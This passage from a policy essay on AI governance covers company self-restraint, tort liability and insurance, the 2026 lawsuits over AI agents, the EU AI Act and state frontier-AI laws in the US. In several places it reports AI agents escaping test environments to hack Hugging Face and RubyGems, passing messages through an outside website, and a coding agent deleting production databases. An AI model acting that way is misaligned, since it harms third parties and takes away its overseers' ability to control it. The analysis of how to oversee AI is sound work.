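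The best defence of voluntary restraint is that companies have already practised it. OpenAI gave up a release, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in a close race, before any law required them to. Such measures can also make later legislation easier. A legislator who wants to require embedded evaluators can now study a working example, and companies that already have them will find it harder to claim that they are impractical.

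Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company can withdraw its voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February, and it also sets the standard by which others judge it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. For one goal, Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, compared the results with those of outside hackers, and declared the goal met almost three months early. The archive makes it harder to abandon a goal quietly, but Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result.

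Some critics think the caution is self-serving. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors, a tactic economists call regulatory capture. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would keep the leader in front. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. The charge is also less plausible for the November delay than for a law, because the delay gave Anthropic's rivals six weeks to catch up.

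thezvi makes a more damaging criticism. By staying at the front in order to influence the others, Anthropic gives them a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are not good enough, this is a poor trade. Much depends on whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe at all, which Amodei believes, though thezvi says he never explains why. Amodei also promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise, but the people who would make that judgement have spent years and billions of dollars on the opposite assumption.

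Voluntary restraint does best on pace. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training within weeks of an incident, sooner than a legislature could have voted. Its record on notice is mixed, because developers see the evidence first but have misread it, and only Anthropic is known to have given evaluators the kind of access that METR has. Companies pass the stop test only when they choose to. Voluntary restraint is weakest on reach. No Chinese developer signed the Accord, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a long American pause could end with a less cautious developer in the lead.

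A company that pauses its own work coerces nobody, so there is little danger that it will abuse the power to pause. The danger is that it will misuse the technology when it is not pausing. Voters cannot remove its executives, and the board committee in the Accord answers to the shareholders of the company it oversees.

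## Liability, insurance and lawsuits

The directors of an AI company answer to its shareholders, and shareholders lose money when a court orders the company to pay for harm it has caused. Tort law lets injured people claim such payments, even if they never had a contract with the company.

### Negligence and strict liability

In most accident cases, the injured person must prove that the defendant negligently skipped a precaution and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a passer-by hit by rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour whose hand is bitten off by a pet tiger. The law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks no matter how careful people are. Weil thinks frontier AI development should count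 as abnormally dangerous, though courts have traditionally used the category for physical hazards.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters because nobody has settled what a careful AI developer does. If an agent escaped and caused harm even though its developer had used every safeguard known to the industry, the victims would probably get nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay, which gives it a reason to invent better safeguards, or not to train a model it cannot make safe.

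Strict liability can also make companies too cautious, because they pay for all the harm their products do but collect only part of the benefit. In the 1980s several American manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines after many lawsuits, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate injured children as an alternative to suing.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Neither rule works well against a judgment-proof company, which could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $2 billion a year. If the courts could seize only $500 billion from the developer, the developer would expect to pay $0.5 billion a year. The real gap might be wider, since the company's shares would collapse after such a disaster, leaving less to seize.

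In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to fill this gap with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. A company would pay them when it caused a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. If the developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a related near miss, punitive damages of $30 billion per near miss would cost it an average of $1.5 billion a year (0.05 × $30 billion). Adding the $0.5 billion brings the total to the full $2 billion.

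The right award depends on the same disputed probabilities as a tax on the risk would. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award should be $3 billion rather than $30 billion.

American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's argument, identifies two obstacles in current law, the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, a $30 billion award would be 300 times the compensation. Weil does have a precedent from 1993, when the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. A court might accept similar reasoning about AI,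 but a $2 trillion disaster that has never happened is much more speculative.

Another problem is that a company might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In the example, halving the chance of a near miss without affecting the chance of catastrophe saves the company $0.75 billion a year. Halving the chance of catastrophe without affecting near misses saves it only $0.25 billion, though it is worth $1 billion to society. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of his summary, and says damages should be highest for the kinds of near miss that become rarer when the catastrophic risk falls. That principle is right, but courts would have to know which precautions reduce both near misses and catastrophic risk. A company could also save $30 billion by hiding a near miss, so the scheme needs a duty to report incidents and severe penalties for concealing them.

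Liability after the event cannot deter extinction, because there would be no court to award damages, nobody to collect them and no owners left to bankrupt. Damages for near misses could help, since companies would pay them before any extinction, but only if near misses happen, and only up to what the company owns. For example, if a company owns $500 billion and has a 5% chance of a near miss each year, taking everything it owns after a near miss would add only $25 billion a year to its expected costs. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year has an expected cost of $8 trillion a year. A company that had to pay that would close, so charging the full amount would amount to a ban.

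### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a framework in which the required coverage increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check developers' safeguards. This already happens on a small scale. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often test AI systems in simulations before covering them, which works as a kind of audit.

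But the cover is tiny compared with the risk. According to the same article, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. A fair price for a $50 million policy against the hypothetical $2 trillion disaster would be about $50,000 a year, which would barely pay for an inspection.

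Ordinary businesses are losing cover too. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them, which apply to different parts of a policy. The insurer Berkley excludes more, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. That article adds that very broad exclusions may be ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer. Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) explains that policies without such a clause still cover many AI losses.

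Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, but they may pay less than a policy's overall limit suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) says a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. These policies are also usually written for losses caused by an intruder. In April, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and backups using access the company had given it, so such a policy might not cover the loss.

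Insurers are most worried about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, there will be about 100 a year and almost never more than 140, so a premium of $14,000 per customer will almost always cover them. If all the customers use the same model and one fault in it triggers every claim, the average cost is the same, but about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted in aicentral's *The coverage gap*, says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but cannot price a failure in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once.

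### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not sell enough cover for nuclear power stations. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and in 2024 extended it for another 40 years. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

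The US scheme for pooling nuclear liability guarantees that victims of a moderate accident get paid. Insurers paid out about $70 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Pooling also gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety, and they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants the same year. AI developers in a similar pool might want to know much more about their rivals' safeguards.

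But the scheme would not fix the incentives of a company that could cause a much larger disaster. With a cap of $16 billion, the developer in the example would expect to pay at most $16 million a year for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Compensation for the Fukushima accident in Japan has already reached several times the American cap. Price-Anderson is tolerable largely because a regulator licenses and inspects every reactor. Some industry officials want the American government to provide a liability backstop for AI. Without licensing, a backstop would shift the risk to taxpayers and leave developers with less reason to reduce it.

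### The lawsuits of 2026

Much of the AI litigation so far involves people who say a chatbot hurt them or a relative. In February a court in San Francisco coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In several newer suits, shown in the table, plaintiffs ask judges to control how companies develop AI.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main order sought |
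|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without outside oversight (requested in September) |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | OpenAI | No unauthorised access to other people's computers |
| October | Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |
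| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No development or release of anything more capable than each company's best current model |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Safer practices, surrender of profits, and civil penalties |

LASST sued OpenAI because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, would not. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that Hugging Face had indicated it would take no legal action and had agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, so he thought it was important that "somebody do it" (interview carried in *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, California Political Review, 2026). Victims can't always be relied on to enforce the law, because they may have business reasons to stay on good terms with the company that harmed them.

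LASST was not hacked, so it has to show that it has the right to sue. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge an unlawful business practice that cost it money or property. LASST claims it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that LASST would be warning people about dangerous technology anyway.

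The harder question is what OpenAI knew, because the state's anti-hacking law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of causing the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. LASST points to the company's decision to turn off safeguards and give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The alerts in June help this argument, although OpenAI may have misjudged them rather than chosen to ignore them. A California law, AB 316, prevents developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defence, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the group seeks no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

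The four nonprofits behind the suit of 12 November are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They use the same Unfair Competition Law and the same theory of standing, as HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* explains. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that their complaint calls unlawful:

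- recursive self-improvement
- work towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deployment of advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deployment of models that break into other people's computers
- deployment of models that their developers might lose control of

A judge could easily agree that hacking is unlawful, but it is much harder to show that training a more capable model is unlawful, because no statute forbids it. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the companies violate California's public policy in favour of safe AI and create a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeal court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. California judges may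 also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy, as ordering a freeze on the leading AI companies surely would.

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, it also cites a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told American regulators that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. It is fair to hold companies to their own words, but if candid statements lose them lawsuits, executives will say less. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit that puts pressure on companies from the opposite direction, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division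 of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

California's own suit has better prospects, because the attorney general does not have to show that the state lost money. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. This claim may be easier to prove, since it requires comparing the company's statements with its records.

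The fines would hardly matter to OpenAI, far less than an order to change how it tests its models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 700 agents in the attack as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $3.5 million.

By mid-November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit, California's suit or Florida's request. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that after Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. Florida's filing probably did not cause the pause, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier.

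### How much liability can do

The best argument for liability is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the accident. No regulation required OpenAI to check whether its test contained impossible tasks, but a duty to pay for the harm would have covered that mistake and any other. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its systems best. For this reason, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main tool. He is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation is in place.

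Those who doubt that liability is enough have the better argument for the largest risks. Besides the insolvency problem, a plaintiff has to prove who caused the harm. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from three chatbots and a textbook, each developer can say that the attack would have happened without its model. Strict liability does not remove this difficulty. Courts are also slow. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008. An AI company could train many generations of models in 19 years, and executives who expect to leave before a case ends have less reason to worry about the outcome.

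Liability does reasonably well on notice after an accident, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but it gives little warning beforehand. Its pace is mixed because the duty to pay applies to a new kind of system immediately, but payment may take decades. Its reach is good within the United States, where one court in San Francisco could bind five leading developers, but a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore the judgment. Liability does best on restraint, because judges must hear both sides and give reasons, and their decisions can be appealed.

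Damages cannot stop a danger before it does harm, so that test depends on injunctions. A judge can order a company to stop within days if the threat is clear enough. But the nonprofits want a judge to halt a whole line of technology, which would be an exceptional use of an ordinary lawsuit. The judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable" and when the freeze should end, without a technical agency's staff or a legislature's mandate.

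## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has given officials with a legislative mandate the job of judging dangerous models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest binding law in force for general-purpose AI. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid system in which the European Commission, the Union's executive, shares enforcement with the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so it is the body that deals with frontier developers.

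### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

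Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, these are models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that number in about a month. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

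The notification rule, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, gives a developer two weeks to tell the Commission once a model meets the condition for high impact capabilities, or once the developer knows that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers are expected to know this before training ends, because they have to reserve computing power in advance. The Commission can therefore learn about a large model while it is still in training. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

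The threshold is a number of operations, and developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with fewer. If the number needed fell by half every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ FLOP in three years, and a slightly weaker model would fall below the threshold and avoid the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament or the member states can veto the change. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP.

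### Duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, which according to the European Commission include loss of control
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against theft and intrusion

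The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do these things. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all.

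The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and models that improve other models among the possible causes. A company that signs the Code must decide in advance how much of this risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. But the company chooses the level and does most of the measuring. In an open letter to European leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the Union to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

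The Code also gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, so the deadline would not have helped in May and June 2026, when OpenAI's staff misread the early warnings.

### Fines and recalls

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, interview its staff, test its models and require it to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

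For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million. In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI's annualised revenue would pass $20 billion that year and that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, so the fine would equal about 30 hours of spending on computing. A developer that expected to gain a month's lead by skipping a safety test might well think the fine worth paying.

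A ban on sales would hurt more, but lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can impose one. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, says it cannot restrict them and can only impose fines (MLex, 2026). The disagreement stems from Article 93 of the Act, which lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with a fine for refusing. The Commission therefore has the power Regnier described, but a company willing to pay the fine could test how far that power goes.

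### Five months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

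Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer break-ins before telling the public. But in September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no incident report on this, or on its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, which leaves room for a narrow interpretation.

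On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. It had not fined anyone under these rules or withdrawn a model.

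The Union has relaxed other parts of the law. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the duties for models with systemic risk or the August date for enforcing them. The delay therefore matters much more for discrimination and faulty products than for superintelligence.

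### Models that nobody sells

The AI Act mostly regulates products, but a developer could lose control of a model long before turning it into a product. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It does not address a test that was meant to stay in a sealed environment but reached the outside world.

| How the developer uses the model | Do the duties for systemic risk apply? |
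|---|---|
| Sells it in the Union | Yes |
| Is still testing it, and plans to sell it in the Union | The Commission says yes, but some lawyers doubt it |
| Uses it only inside the company, which sells other models in the Union | Disputed |
| Uses it only outside the Union and sells nothing there | Almost certainly not |
| Supplies it only for military or national security purposes | No |

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. It also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who sees no clear consensus on this because the Act is built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The Commission also told MLex that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide this case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky,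 a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty.

Recital 97 in the Act's preamble can be cited both for and against regulating models that a company uses only internally. It exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission could argue that a model which writes the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. It could also argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that the summer's break-ins show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both arguments are reasonable, but recitals are not binding by themselves and no court has ruled on either argument.

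This gap matters more if recursive self-improvement is near. A developer could keep its most capable model in-house for months and use it to build successors, while selling Europeans an older one that complies with every rule. If the courts accept the broad reading of the exemption, the Union would have to amend the Act to close the gap, and the in-house model might be obsolete before the amendment came into force.

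The European Commission applies the Act to anyone who puts a model on the Union's market, wherever they are based, so it covers Chinese developers such as DeepSeek as well as American ones. The Commission has more power over companies that want European customers than over developers with no European business, over whom it has little. Scannell adds that removing a model from the market might achieve little if people can still download it.

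### Britain's testers

Britain has no law for frontier AI, but its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and is among the world's best testers of these models. The European unit that enforces the rules for advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission was adding 38 staff to the AI Office at the time, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

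The Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Companies may be more candid with a body that cannot fine them, and the Institute can change its tests as the technology changes. But a developer can refuse to cooperate, and the Institute cannot delay a release, however bad the results. Its tests had shown what models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but it could not make OpenAI supervise them better. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain still had no such law in late 2026.

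### Whether the rules hold Europe back

Many European executives think the Act will leave the continent with strict rules and no industry to apply them to. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Union to suspend important parts of the Act for two years. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it said the rules would throttle frontier AI in Europe.

Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI development. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they are unlikely to have caused this gap, unless they discouraged investors in advance. Differences in capital and energy prices probably matter more. The evidence that regulation delays products is stronger. In 2024 Meta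 withheld from the Union a model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulators, although the dispute was mainly about data protection. The strictest duties also fall mostly on American companies, because few European ones train models large enough to be covered. Mistral signed the Code in the same month that its chief executive asked for a delay.

The usual reply is that developers will accept the rules because they want access to a rich market of about 450 million people. If the company with a turnover of $20 billion earns a fifth of it in the Union, leaving would cost it $4 billion a year in revenue, nearly seven times the largest fine. Following one set of safety procedures everywhere may also be cheaper than running a separate one for Europe, in which case people elsewhere benefit too.

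But this leverage depends on how much the developer values European sales. A company that believed it was months away from superintelligence might readily give up $4 billion. The US government can also retaliate against enforcement. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump said the Union would pay "a very big price".

### The Act against the five tests

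The Act helps EU officials learn about large models and their failures by requiring developers to declare the models and report serious incidents. Staff can also report their employer anonymously (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). But in 2026, officials still learned of some failures from journalists.

The Act has a weakness on the stop test, because a company could obey a recall by switching off a model for European customers and still run it in a data centre in California. Such a recall would not have protected Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked from inside a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin quoted by Soares, suggests requiring a developer to restrict its models' access to the internet until it has fixed the problem. That would be more useful, provided the Act covers models in testing.

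The Act covers companies that sell in Europe well, but others poorly. Its pace is also uneven. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new law, and it sent its first questions within a month of gaining its powers. But nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had not opened a formal case.

Companies have a right to be heard and can challenge fines in the Union's courts, which restrains regulators. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. If the Commission is lenient with an American developer to avoid tariffs, the developer has no reason to sue, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the leniency was due to weak evidence or politics.

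## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Most leading developers are American, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law written for frontier AI, while California, New York and Illinois had. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first tried to regulate advanced AI in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have asked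 a court to stop a violation or impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

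Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the vetoed bill a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, so it also targets the largest developers. The legislature dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the compulsory audits and the penalties based on training cost. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. Newsom may have accepted the crude threshold the second time because it does less damage when the duties are light.

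### What the laws require

SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which is the company's own plan for measuring dangerous capabilities, reducing catastrophic risk, protecting model weights and managing the models it uses internally. The law does not define how much risk is acceptable, but the state can fine a company for not following its published framework.

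Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it does not require developers to keep such promises.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it substantially (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendment she signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of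 earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which restored the audits. California then passed two laws about the auditors, SB 813 and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
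| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as SB 53 | Auditors that want the state to recognise their expertise | AI auditors |
| **What they must publish** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by its release | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit within 30 days | Nothing, but they report to the state yearly on their methods | Details for a public registry |
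| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None | None |
| **Outside audit of developers** | No | No | Every year | Voluntary | Not required |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | Loss of recognition | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
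| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | 1 January 2027, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| **Can an official stop a dangerous model?** | No | No | No | No | No |

New York and Illinois come closest to licensing. In both states, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. But under the final text of RAISE, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the statement covers only matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts. Officials cannot reject a statement on the ground that the model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is about what the smallest company covered by the rule earns in a minute.

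The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a more serious requirement. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result, but it chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The auditor also judges the developer only against the developer's own plan, as the auditors in the White House Accord do.

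Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors. California will recognise auditors, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states explicitly that developers do not have to hire one. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to set safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed that provision. The two states' laws could still work together if developers hired California-recognised organisations for their Illinois audits. From 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits are due, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

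### A model that exceeds its permitted scope

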